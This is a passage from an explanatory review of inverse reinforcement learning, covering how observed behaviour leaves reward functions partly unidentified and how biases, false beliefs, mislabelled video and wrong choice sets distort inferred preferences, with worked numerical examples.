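### Comparing sources of evidence

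Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn results of this kind into a general way of comparing data sources. They treat a source as a function, f, that takes a reward function and returns the data it would lead to, in unlimited quantity. If f returns the same data for two reward functions, nothing from that source can separate them. They treat a use for the inferred reward in the same way, as a function, g. For example, g might return the best policy in a particular environment. The source is good enough for that use if, for any two reward functions R₁ and R₂,

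f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

Reward functions that the data can't separate must all lead to the same answer to the researcher's question. One data source is less ambiguous than another if it separates every pair of reward functions that the other separates, and some further pairs.

Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on the next state as well as the current state and action, which adds another ambiguity. The table shows what remains undetermined in a fixed, known environment.

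| What the researcher observes | What he still can't determine |
| --- | --- |
| The value of every action in every state | How the reward for an action divides among its possible outcomes |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy | The same, plus any potential shaping |
| A perfect policy, including every tie for best | Anything that leaves the same actions best |
| Noisy comparisons between stretches of behaviour | Only the rewards for transitions that can't happen |

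The driver at the junction shows that different rewards for individual outcomes can have the same average. If she cares only about time, she loses 1.8 points on a clear motorway and 3.8 on a jammed one. With jams on one evening in ten, her average loss is 2 points. A second driver, who hates jams, loses 0.8 points on a clear motorway and 12.8 on a jammed one. Her average loss is also 2 points, so she takes the motorway exactly as often as the first driver.

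The last row of the table describes a person with a fixed reward function who compares pairs of short sequences and makes more mistakes when the two are close in value. Skalse and colleagues prove that these noisy comparisons leave less ambiguity about the reward function than perfect ones. As with the woman in the hall, how often the person makes mistakes shows how far apart the two sequences are in value. They add that this result depends on Boltzmann noise and does not hold for many other kinds of noise.

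Recorded behaviour usually fits more reward functions than the full policy does, because the demonstrator may never enter some of the states. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator eventually tries everything she can reach, but a perfectly rational one doesn't. If the woman never goes down to the cellar of the house, the rewards inside it are almost unconstrained. Going down must not be worth it to her overall, so the cellar could contain something worth 1,000 points as long as the penalty for taking the stairs is large enough.

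### When the leftover ambiguity does harm

Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the researcher only wants a machine to do the same task in the same environment. A robot following any of the three reward functions for the house would go to the kitchen and stay there. Skalse and colleagues find that, in a fixed environment, the ambiguity of most data sources doesn't prevent a researcher from computing the best policy. Skalse and Abate (2024) similarly explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an incorrect reward function that produces the right behaviour is good enough for someone who wants to imitate a demonstrator, but not for someone who wants to know her preferences.

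Reward functions that fit the same behaviour can make different predictions when the environment changes. Suppose somebody locks the kitchen door while the woman is in the hall. If she likes being in the kitchen, she has no reason to push at the door, because pushing gets her nothing. If she likes arriving, the prediction depends on what earns the 9 points. When the door was open, walking towards the kitchen always took her there, so we can't tell from the data whether the reward is for the act of walking or for arriving. If it is for arriving, pushing at the locked door still gets her nothing. But if it is for the act, each push earns another 9 points, and the reward function predicts that she will push for ever.

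The prediction is wrong because the 9 points include the potential of the kitchen, which later rewards cancelled while the door was open. With the door locked, she no longer reaches the kitchen, so that potential is not cancelled.

Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for rewards that can depend on the next state. When some actions have different consequences in the new environment than in the old one, we can assign those actions any average rewards in the new environment, and some reward function will match them while still fitting all the data from the old environment.

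The two drivers behaved identically before, but their choices would differ if the motorway began to jam on eight evenings in ten. Its average penalty would rise to 3.4 points for the driver who minds only the time and to 10.4 for the one who hates jams, while the coast road's would stay at 3 points for both. With α at 1, the first driver would take the coast road on 60 per cent of evenings and the second on more than 99.9 per cent.

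The main argument for inferring a reward function instead of copying the policy was that the reward function would carry over to new situations. Cao and colleagues connect this with a criticism the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. Lucas argued that people change their decision rules when government policy changes, so forecasts based on the old rules will fail. A forecaster needs to know people's actual rewards, and a reward function that only reproduces their past behaviour may not be enough.

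Some changes don't make the reward functions' predictions differ, though, and the shaping formula shows which. Suppose the driver has two other routes home when the coast road closes. The closure doesn't change where those routes lead, so the potentials still cancel, and every reward function that fitted a Boltzmann-rational driver's old choices makes the same prediction about her new ones. But if a perfect driver always took the coast road, we can't tell from her record which of the other two routes she prefers.

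A change in price is also safe if it doesn't alter what happens after each choice. It adds the same known amount to every candidate reward function, and the differences between the candidates still cancel. The Danish car tax is roughly such a change, if economists can work out what a krone is worth to buyers in units of reward. But a lower tax might also affect the resale value of every car on the road, which would change the dynamics.

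Watching what the woman does when the door is locked would help to tell the candidate reward functions apart. Cao and colleagues prove that data from two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount rates, can determine the reward up to a constant.

### Picking one reward from many

Software usually has to output a single reward function, so something other than the data must select it. Magnac and Thesmar fix the reward of one "anchor" action in each state in advance, an approach Kang describes as standard in economics. In Rust's model of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, with a cost that the researcher specifies. Once the anchor rewards are fixed, the policy determines all the other rewards.

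Kang calls this a normalisation and not a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. That is fair as long as the dynamics stay the same. In the house, however, what the woman appears to want depends on the choice of anchor. If the researcher sets the reward for staying put to zero in both rooms, he gets the reward function of someone who likes arriving. If he sets the reward for walking to zero, he gets the reward function of someone who likes being in the kitchen. The anchor also determines what his model predicts when the dynamics change, as they do when the door is locked.

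Some methods involve an implicit choice of V. The simplest way to use the theorem is to set V to zero everywhere, which makes the reward for an action proportional to the log of its probability. For the woman in the house, this gives a function much like the one in the third column of the table, in which she has no goal and just dislikes departing from her routine. Cao and colleagues point out that a common family of IRL methods in effect assumes a constant V, and so treats the demonstrator as if she never looked ahead.

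Machine-learning researchers have also tried to make software find the potential for itself. In adversarial IRL, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, a classifier learns to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from a computer's imitation of it, using a score of the form

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Researchers hope that g will be the real reward and h the potential. Kang shows that if training succeeds completely, the score equals the log of the demonstrator's choice probabilities, which a researcher could have found by counting choices. The score splits correctly into g and h only if the reward depends on the state alone, the dynamics are deterministic, the states are suitably connected and covered by the data, and training reaches an exact optimum. If any of these conditions fails, the ambiguity returns.

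Requiring the reward to depend only on the state assumes a lot about a person. In the house, it would mean that the kitchen is better than the hall by the same amount whichever room the woman is in. Her choices imply a difference of 0.9 in one room and 1.9 in the other, so no state-only reward function fits them.

Other recent methods select a reward more explicitly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that shaping leaves the likelihood of the data unchanged, so many reward functions tie for the highest likelihood. It adds a normalisation to pick one of them. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) narrows the set by assuming that the reward has a simple structure. In the house, even a crude preference for simplicity would pick out the first reward function, because it has one nonzero entry and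 every other candidate has at least two. However, what people want is not necessarily simple.

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, use least squares to choose a standard representative from the set of compatible reward functions, then work out how accurately a limited amount of data can estimate it. They note that this choice doesn't remove the ambiguity.

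The theorem now covers much more than small tables of states and actions. Belomestny and colleagues describe the full set of compatible rewards for continuous states, such as a car's position. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result to continuous actions too, such as the angle of a steering wheel. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) finds the same limit in diffusion policies, a type of robot controller that produces an action by starting with random numbers and gradually removing the noise. The paper's method can rank the actions within any one state exactly, but it cannot compare one state with another because each state has its own unknown offset.

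Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that learning can be fast. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the weights falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. But they measure error so that changes in the reward that hardly affect behaviour count for little, and changes that don't affect it at all count for nothing. More visits to the house would improve the researcher's estimates of the 0.9 and the 1.9 but would give him no information about the potentials.

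## Separating what people want from what they believe and get wrong

So far we have assumed that the demonstrator knows how the world works and either chooses the best action or misses it at random. Real people have false beliefs, and their mistakes follow patterns. Suppose the driver at the junction takes the coast road because she thinks the motorway is closed, although it reopened last week. An algorithm that assumes she knows it is open will infer that she likes the sea view. Other people know all the facts and still leave a paper until the night before the deadline.

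*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a woman playing poker. She has a full house and must call or fold. Her opponent can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and believe, based on the odds, that his hand is weaker. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the tens. These two reward functions are opposites, but each explains the call when paired with the corresponding belief.

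Watching her play a hand in which she could see his cards would help. But Armstrong and Mindermann add that when we infer other people's motives this way, we already assume a great deal about how they think.

### Four explanations of one drive home

Armstrong and Mindermann use the word *planner* for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour. If p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy, then

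p(R) = π

The planner includes all of the person's skill, biases and blind spots. A behavioural model is a researcher's guess at the planner. The researcher observes only the policy π and has to divide it into a planner p and a reward function R.

If the driver takes the motorway every evening and gets home early, at least four pairs of planner and reward function fit her behaviour perfectly. A machine designed to help her would act differently under each pair.

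| Planner | Reward function | How to help her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picks the best route | Likes getting home early | Find a faster route |
| Picks the worst route | Likes getting home late | Slow her down |
| Takes the motorway regardless of reward | None | Nothing would help or harm her |
| Picks whatever pays most at once | One point for taking the motorway | Keep her on the motorway |

The anti-rational driver in the second row fits because two reversals cancel. If −p is the planner that produces, for any reward function, the policy p would produce for its opposite, then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. The hard-wired driver in the third row fits with any reward function, because her planner produces the same policy for all of them. So for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, and behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

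Data from a second environment can reduce the ambiguity caused by potential shaping, but they don't help here, because the policy already covers every situation and all four pairs reproduce it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier theorem to show how much harm this could do. Whatever policy a machine adopts, some reward function fits the person's behaviour but would make that policy lose a lot of reward, at least half of the largest loss possible for any policy under any reward function.

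### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

Nobody would take the anti-rational driver seriously, and an obvious reply is that scientists should prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference doesn't solve the problem. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. The argument has four steps:

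1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function that fit the behaviour can run one on the other to get the policy. A program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
2. A program for the hard-wired pair is hardly longer than a program for the policy. It needs only the policy and an instruction to ignore the reward. The pair in the fourth row needs only the policy, a rule that gives a point for following it, and a planner that picks the highest immediate reward.
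3. These strange pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits.
4. The anti-rational version of the true pair is the true pair with two minus signs added, so it is about as simple as the true pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the hard-wired one. The true pair has to specify the size of each of the person's mistakes. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes what each person would pay, but not how much of that price comes from liking chocolate and how much from the influence of an irrelevant number. People also disagree about how to make such divisions. When researchers argued for one answer to a puzzle about gambles, some participants changed their minds about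 which choice was rational.

The theorem assumes that the researcher knows the policy and the environment perfectly, which is more than he would know in practice. It also assumes a "reasonable" programming language, one in which the constructions above take only short programs. Without that condition, someone could invent a language in which the true pair has a one-character program.

The phrase "about as simple" is a weaker point. A common simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in its program. If the two minus signs take ten bits, the anti-rational version of the true pair is about a thousand times less likely than the true pair, which is enough to dismiss it. But this prior doesn't help against the hard-wired planner if the true pair needs thousands of bits more than the policy.

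Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the strange pairs still score well if the measure also counts a program's running time. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the hard-wired pair, but it would still allow a driver who is hard-wired in some situations and collects points for following her policy in others.

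Another reply is that many biases may be the best way to use a limited brain, so that people are rational once we account for the time and effort that thinking takes. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that this would be extremely difficult to work out in practice, and that it assumes people's goals roughly match what evolution selected for, which they don't.

The best objection to the theorem is that people infer each other's wants every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation. These *normative assumptions*, as they call them, cover which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. IRL is therefore still possible, but only if the researcher supplies such assumptions, and how well it works depends on which ones he chooses.

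### Alice's paper

Steinhardt and Evans tested what happens when the assumption is wrong. In their simulation, Alice has nine days to write a paper. Each day she either works, which has a utility of -1, or waits, which has a utility of 0. If she works, she later receives a reward, R, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. After the ninth day she can no longer get the reward. The algorithm is given the utility of working and the penalty, and has to infer R.

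A rational Alice would write the paper on the first day or not at all. The simulated Alice puts it off for eight days and writes it on the ninth, as many people do with things they care about.

One explanation is *hyperbolic discounting*. Standard IRL assumes that each further step of delay reduces a reward by the same proportion. With hyperbolic discounting, a reward t steps away instead counts for this fraction of its full value:

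1 / (1 + kt)

where k measures impatience. If k is 1, a reward tomorrow counts for half as much as one today, but a reward in ten days counts for almost as much as one in nine.

This can lead to procrastination. Suppose the paper is worth 20 points to Alice and the points arrive nine days after she does the work. Working today is worth −1 + 20/10, or 1 point. Working tomorrow, as she sees it today, is worth −1/2 + 20/11, or about 1.3 points, so she decides to wait. She makes the same decision each day until the last, when the alternative to working is getting nothing.

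Steinhardt and Evans compared two models of Alice's behaviour. The "optimal" model assumed that she plans rationally, with an unknown amount of random noise. After six days of observing her wait, an algorithm using this model assigned a very high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the effort of writing it. When she finally wrote it, the algorithm's estimate of the paper's value to her returned to roughly where it had started, because it now attributed the whole episode to noise. The other model allowed for both noise and hyperbolic discounting of unknown strength. An algorithm using that model never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring about the paper. The difference between the two algorithms' estimates would be larger with a longer deadline.

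The better model worked because it included Alice's actual bias. People miss deadlines for other reasons too. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month ahead, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because they misjudged how long the work would take. An algorithm that attributed the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night. A machine acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

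### Buying a gym membership

Knowing that someone discounts hyperbolically doesn't determine what she will do. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a person who can buy a gym membership, which loses her 1 point, then exercise, which loses her 16, and then gain 30 from the benefits. If her discount parameter k is 1, then when she is deciding whether to buy, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 point. Once she has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1 point, so she would rather go home.

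Three people with the same reward function and the same discounting might deal with this in different ways. A *resolute* person keeps to her original plan and exercises. A *naive* person buys the membership, expecting to exercise, but then goes home instead. A *sophisticated* person foresees that she won't exercise, so she never buys it.

Changes of mind like this can occur with any kind of discounting except the exponential kind that standard IRL assumes. Skalse and Abate examined what an observer could learn from unlimited data on a person who discounts in another way, if the observer also knew her exact discounting and which of the three kinds of person she was. In nearly every environment, her reward function would still be too uncertain for the observer to work out what she should do if she discounted exponentially at a given rate, which a machine built to help her act consistently over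 time would need to know. The only case they do not rule out is one where both kinds of discounting give the next step the same weight relative to the present. Steinhardt and Evans could learn something about Alice because they had fixed everything in her reward function except one number.

### Ninety-nine dull days

Some wrong models also predict behaviour very well. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, a person does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the 100th. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model with the right goal and exactly the right plan for reaching it is correct on all 100. But a model with the right goal and a slightly wrong plan might mispredict two days. It would then score 98 and look worse than the model that is completely wrong about what she wants.

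The difference appears when circumstances change. If someone offers her a shortcut to the goal on day 50, the algorithm that inferred she enjoys the work will predict that she'll refuse.

Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that details of behaviour would reveal a person's motive, since someone studying for an exam studies differently from someone reading for pleasure. They think the objection is reasonable but that such details are not a reliable guide. Linguists hold, for example, that sentences have a tree structure, yet the language models that best predicted the next word treated sentences more or less as strings. Models built on trees did worse, apparently because the structure rarely mattered to the prediction.

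Short recordings make the problem worse, because they seldom include the 100th day. Most available data show many people briefly instead of one person for a long time. Steinhardt and Evans compare this to polling different people each week. If a candidate's support rises by two points, 2 per cent of voters may have switched to her, or 6 per cent may have switched to her and 4 per cent away. Similarly, a thousand clips of people at their desks don't show which of them like the work and which are trying to pass an exam.

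### Learning the mistakes from data

Since nobody can list every human bias, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from behaviour instead of assuming one. They knew of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, so they added assumptions to get round it. They assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. One version of their method also used some tasks for which the demonstrator's reward function was known. The other used no known rewards but assumed that the demonstrator was close to rational.

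The learned planner was a neural network that took a map and a reward function and produced a policy. Once the network had learned to imitate the demonstrator's planning, the algorithm could infer the demonstrator's rewards by adjusting the reward function until the network's policy matched the observed one. In the version without known rewards, the algorithm first trained the network to imitate a perfectly rational agent, then learned the planner and the rewards together.

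Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated demonstrators moving around small grids, with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. The six demonstrators were a rational planner, a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner that could see only nearby rewards, and two planners that were either overconfident or underconfident about where a move would take them. Each also had a noisy version. The score is the reward a perfect planner would collect by following the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the most it could have collected. The table averages the scores over the six demonstrators, separately for the noisy and noiseless versions.

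| Method | Without noise | With noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assume perfect planning | 87 | 47 |
| Assume Boltzmann-rational planning | 75 | 85 |
| Learn the planner, with some rewards known | 87 | 92 |
| Learn the planner, starting from perfect planning | 87 | 86 |
| Assume perfect planning, with an exact planner | 96 | 48 |

The first four methods all used the neural network, which only approximates planning. Among these, the methods that learned the planner did best overall. But when the demonstrators were not noisy, an exact calculation that ignored their biases (last row) beat every method that tried to learn them. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using a network was much larger than the gain from learning biases. That is fair for the demonstrators without noise, but for the noisy ones, learning the planner worked far better than the exact calculation. Networks have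 also improved a great deal since 2019, so the loss from approximation may now be smaller.

The assumption of near-rationality, however, was essential. When Shah and colleagues left out the initial training on a rational agent, the average score fell to 3 per cent or less, because the algorithm could not tell a demonstrator who maximises a reward from one who minimises its negative. Assuming that people plan the same way across tasks is also a strong assumption because, as Shah and colleagues point out, people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. For example, someone who manages money carefully may often miss deadlines.

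A bias can even help a researcher who knows about it infer what a person wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a hole who can try for one of two rewards at some risk. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her choice doesn't show which one she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, which shows her preference.

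### False beliefs

The driver who thinks the motorway is closed may be planning perfectly well, but with the wrong dynamics. Reddy, Dragan and Levine, in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a method for people like her in 2018. They keep the causal entropy model from the previous section but replace the true dynamics, T, with the dynamics the person believes in, T̂:

Q(s, a) = Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

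The sum runs over the possible next states. The method estimates T̂ from tasks where the researcher already knows the reward function, then uses that estimate to infer rewards in other tasks. For example, if the driver takes the coast road while rushing a sick child to hospital, she presumably thinks that road is faster. The researcher can then stop treating her evening drives there as evidence that she likes the sea.

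Watching a person do one task with a known goal isn't enough to work out her beliefs. When she is trying to reach a single target, anything she does would make sense if she believed that every action leads straight to it. Reddy and colleagues use several tasks with different goals, because no single set of such beliefs would explain her actions in all of them. They can also add a prior that people's beliefs are not too far from the truth.

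Reddy and colleagues tested their method in a simulated grid with a demonstrator who had false beliefs. It learned the reward function accurately, while standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) failed to learn it. They also tried estimating the beliefs and rewards together, without any known rewards. This did better than chance but much worse than their own method, and they connect this weaker performance with Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

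Reddy and colleagues then tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The algorithm inferred from their play that they were acting as if the game ran more slowly than it did. The researchers then used this inference in software that assisted the players. Each time a player pressed a key, it worked out where the player expected the craft to go and chose the thruster that would actually take it there. With this help, players landed successfully much more often and crashed less. They also rated whether their intended actions were carried out at an average of 5.25 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.75 without the help.

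This is good evidence that the algorithm had learned something useful about the players, though not necessarily their beliefs. As Reddy and colleagues acknowledge, people who know the true dynamics may still plan with a simpler version because the real one is too hard to calculate. Slow reactions might look like a belief that the game is slow. The algorithm's help works in any of these cases. But the experiment did not test whether the method can infer what real people want, because the researchers already knew everyone was trying to land between the flags.

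### How wrong the model can be

No behavioural model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters how much error IRL can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for the three standard models, assuming unlimited data. Their weaker criterion for success requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one, and their stronger criterion requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

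| Assumed model | Errors tolerated under the weaker standard | Errors tolerated under the stronger standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect optimality | None | Fails even when the model is right |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong α only |
| Causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong noise level only |

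Assuming Boltzmann rationality is therefore much safer than assuming perfect optimality. A researcher who does so can be wrong about the exact pattern of people's mistakes, as long as people make the right choice more often than any particular wrong one. A wrong α does no harm because it only rescales the rewards. But procrastination violates the condition, because Alice's most common choice is to wait when a rational person would work.

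None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate or wrong dynamics under either standard. Skalse and Abate found the discounting result surprising because researchers usually choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily.

Potential shaping explains the problem. Suppose a researcher assumes a discount rate of 0.90, and two reward functions are identical except that one adds 9,000 points for taking a certain step and subtracts 10,000 points on the step that must follow. The researcher's algorithm can't distinguish them, because 9,000 − 0.90 × 10,000 is zero. If the real discount rate of the person being watched is 0.91, the two changes are worth 9,000 − 0.91 × 10,000, or −100 points, to her. The algorithm might return either reward function, and one of them would give her a strong reason to avoid a step she may like.

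The 2023 results only covered whether the inferred reward function was exactly equivalent to the true one, which left open the possibility that a small error in the discount rate might cause only a small error in the reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate measured the size of the error on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. The error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, however close the assumed discount rate is to the real one. This matters in practice because economists' estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

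The same is true of the dynamics. Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery grid, where someone who tries to move right is equally likely to go right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function might give a point for each of these outcomes, while another might take away a point for going straight right and give two points for each diagonal. Both average one point, so the person's behaviour on the slippery grid can't distinguish them. If the grid weren't slippery, trying to move right would always take her straight right, which the first function rewards and the second penalises. False beliefs lead to the same kind of error, because people act on the dynamics they believe in. If a person wrongly thinks the grid is slippery, an algorithm that assumes she knows it isn't may infer almost the opposite of what she wants.

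These are worst cases, though. The guarantee fails if the inference goes badly wrong for even one reward function, and huge rewards that almost cancel may be rare in real life. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of possible reward functions might avoid some of the failures, but the researcher would have to be sure that the set still included the true one.

### Knowing everything a person would do

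In the 2015 essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that more data alone would not expose every mistake a person makes. He imagined having unlimited computing power and a complete record of what a person would do in every possible situation. This would remove the difficulties of reading actions from video and of having too few examples, but he thought that working out what the person wants would still be an unsolved problem.

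A machine with such a record could imitate the person perfectly. To do better than imitate her, it would have to identify her mistakes, which the record doesn't label. Shah and colleagues write that any behaviour could come from a term in the reward function or from a bias in the planner. A more accurate model of the person doesn't help, because two models can make identical predictions but differ on which of her actions she would be glad to avoid. Even a perfect simulation of her brain wouldn't separate her wants from her errors unless someone first decided what to look for in it, though it would predict everything she did.

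Steinhardt and Evans illustrate this with Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if there were a treatment that always worked. He may be in denial about the health risks, or he may think he would start again whatever happened. The theory that Bob values smoking therefore predicts his behaviour correctly in many situations, including ones that have never occurred. Yet Steinhardt and Evans would not expect a helpful machine to offer Bob cigarettes at random moments. They don't regard this as imposing someone else's values on him, since his continuing to smoke doesn't establish that he values it. People who doubt that he does rely on what they know about addiction, which is hard to state as a formal assumption in a model.

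A reader of the essay objected that this was confused. In his view, Bob prefers to smoke but believes that he prefers not to. People who dislike one of their own preferences tend to say that it isn't really theirs, but their behaviour is still evidence of what they prefer. The puzzle arises only for a model that assumes people are right about their own preferences.

This is a reasonable use of the word "preference", and it would suit an economist who wanted to predict cigarette sales. But a machine acting for Bob would still have to choose between the preference he acts on and the one he says he has. Steinhardt and Evans mention one possible basis for choosing, which is that people's decisions may reflect their values better when they have put more into them, for example by thinking for a long time, asking experts or trying out the alternatives. On this view, the machine should give more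 weight to what Bob would decide after a month of careful thought than to his reaching for a cigarette after dinner. But this is also a normative assumption that Bob's smoking can't confirm.

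## How a wrong action label changes the inferred reward

Suppose the researcher has the right behavioural model, so the biases and false beliefs of the last section are no longer a problem. He still has to know what the person did, and a video gives him only frames. For one clip in a known situation, the sum over possible histories from the first section shrinks to a sum over the actions, a, that the person might have taken:

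P(frames | R) = Σₐ P(frames | a) × P(a | R)

P(a | R) comes from the behavioural model, and P(frames | a) depends on how each action looks on video. Treating an action label as a fact keeps only that action's term in the sum over possible actions.

Say a cook's hand goes to a stove knob, either to turn the burner off or to check it. Under reward function A, she wants the sauce off the heat, and she turns the knob on 80 per cent of such occasions and checks it on 20 per cent. Under reward function B, she wants the sauce to go on simmering, and the figures are 20 and 80 per cent. Her fingers hide most of the knob. The frames have a probability of 0.9 if she turned it and 0.3 if she only checked it, so

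P(frames | A) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.78

P(frames | B) = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.42

If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the probability of A rises to 0.78/(0.78 + 0.42), or 65 per cent. An algorithm that treats the label "turned off" as certain calculates 80 per cent instead.

The gap grows quickly with more footage. After ten clips like this one, the odds in favour of A should be about 490 to 1, but the algorithm that treats its labels as correct puts them at about a million to 1. Even 490 to 1 is too high if the clips share a fault, such as a camera angle that makes every check look like a turn. Multiplying the clips' probabilities assumes that the clips are independent evidence.

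The best label also depends on what the cook wants, which the researcher is trying to find out. Given these frames, the probability that she turned the knob is 92 per cent under A but 43 per cent under B, so "checked" would be the better guess under B.

Keeping the labeller's confidence would avoid most of this. A labeller that assigns equal prior probability to turning and checking will be 75 per cent confident that she turned the knob. Using 0.75 and 0.25 in the calculation instead of 0.9 and 0.3 again gives A a probability of 65 per cent, because only their ratio matters. If the labeller learned from kitchens where cooks turn the knob three times out of four, its confidence will be 90 per cent, and using that figure would raise the probability of A to 74 per cent. The researcher therefore has to remove the effect of other cooks' habits from the labeller's confidence before using it.

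### Errors that all point the same way

So far the labels have only made the algorithm too confident, but they can also lead it to the wrong reward function. Suppose B is the cook's real reward function and the labeller calls both movements "turned off". Ten clips, most of them showing her checking the flame, all get that label. The algorithm then computes odds of a million to 1 that she wants the sauce off the heat, and more footage raises those odds. If the two movements look the same on film, the full sum gives the frames the same probability under A and B, so the odds stay even however many clips there are.

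A more accurate labeller can also reverse the conclusion. Suppose it labels every real turn correctly but mislabels some checks as turns. Because A and B are mirror images, the algorithm will eventually settle on A if more than half of the labels are "turned off". For the cook with reward function B, this happens when the labeller mislabels more than three in eight of her checks. It could therefore label nearly 70 per cent of her movements correctly and still lead the algorithm to the wrong reward function.

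Smaller errors also matter if the researcher wants to know how strongly she prefers one thing to another. With α at 1, the cook's true preference for checking over turning is ln(80/20), or 1.39 points. If the labeller gets 2 per cent of her checks wrong, the estimate falls only to 1.29. A slightly unreliable labeller understates the strongest preferences most, such as people's aversion to things they would almost never do. Suppose she would never touch a lit burner, but the labeller wrongly reports a touch in 1 per cent of the clips where her hand passes near one. The algorithm will estimate her preference for not touching it at ln 99, or 4.6 points, whether her real aversion is 10 points or 1,000.

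A researcher who knows the labeller's error rates can correct for them. If the labeller says "turned off" after 90 per cent of real turns and 30 per cent of checks, the cook with reward function B will get that label 42 per cent of the time. Her true rate of turning the knob is then (0.42 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3), or 20 per cent. This is the same equation as for the television and its remote control, but with the two error rates known. To measure those rates, someone must test the labeller on similar footage with known actions, which rarely exists for web video.

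### Options the person never had

The algorithm compares the action named in the label with the other actions the person could have taken. The actions open to her are her *choice set*, and in the Boltzmann-rational model Z is the sum over this set. Steinhardt and Evans warn that if we wrongly believe someone can take an action, we may infer that she places a high value on not taking it.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper buying peanuts. The shop has an expensive packet in flashy packaging and a cheaper, duller one with more peanuts. She notices only the flashy one and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. If the flashy packet was her only option, its probability was 1 under every reward function, so her choice of packet reveals nothing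 about which reward function she has.

An algorithm that learns from video can easily misjudge which actions were available to a person, because much of what limits people is out of shot. For example, a cook may lift a hot pan with a damp tea towel because her oven gloves are in the wash. An algorithm that assumes she could have used the gloves will underestimate how much she minds being burned.

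Freedman and colleagues sorted such errors into five classes and tested each in simulation. They used four grids of 20 by 20 squares, some containing lava, with a goal in the far corner. The reward function had a weight for lava, a weight for each step and a fixed 2 points for the goal. The robot had to infer the two weights. For each class and grid, they drew six random pairs of choice sets. Each pair had one set of paths the simulated person could really take and one set the robot assumed the person could take. The person demonstrated the best path in the real set, and the robot then updated its beliefs twice, once with each set.

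*Regret* is the true reward the robot loses by acting on beliefs it got from the wrong set instead of the right one. In the table, the "best option" is the best path in either set.

| The robot's assumed options | Could the person take the best option? | Robot's confidence | Average regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave out some real ones | Yes | Usually too high | 0.04 |
| Include some extra ones | Yes | Usually too low | −0.04 |
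| Both | Yes | Usually too high | 0.00 |
| Include some extra ones | No | Usually too low | 0.23 |
| Both | No | No clear pattern | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the robot's behaviour often didn't get worse. The average in the last row comes from a few large losses, the worst of which was 24.7 points.

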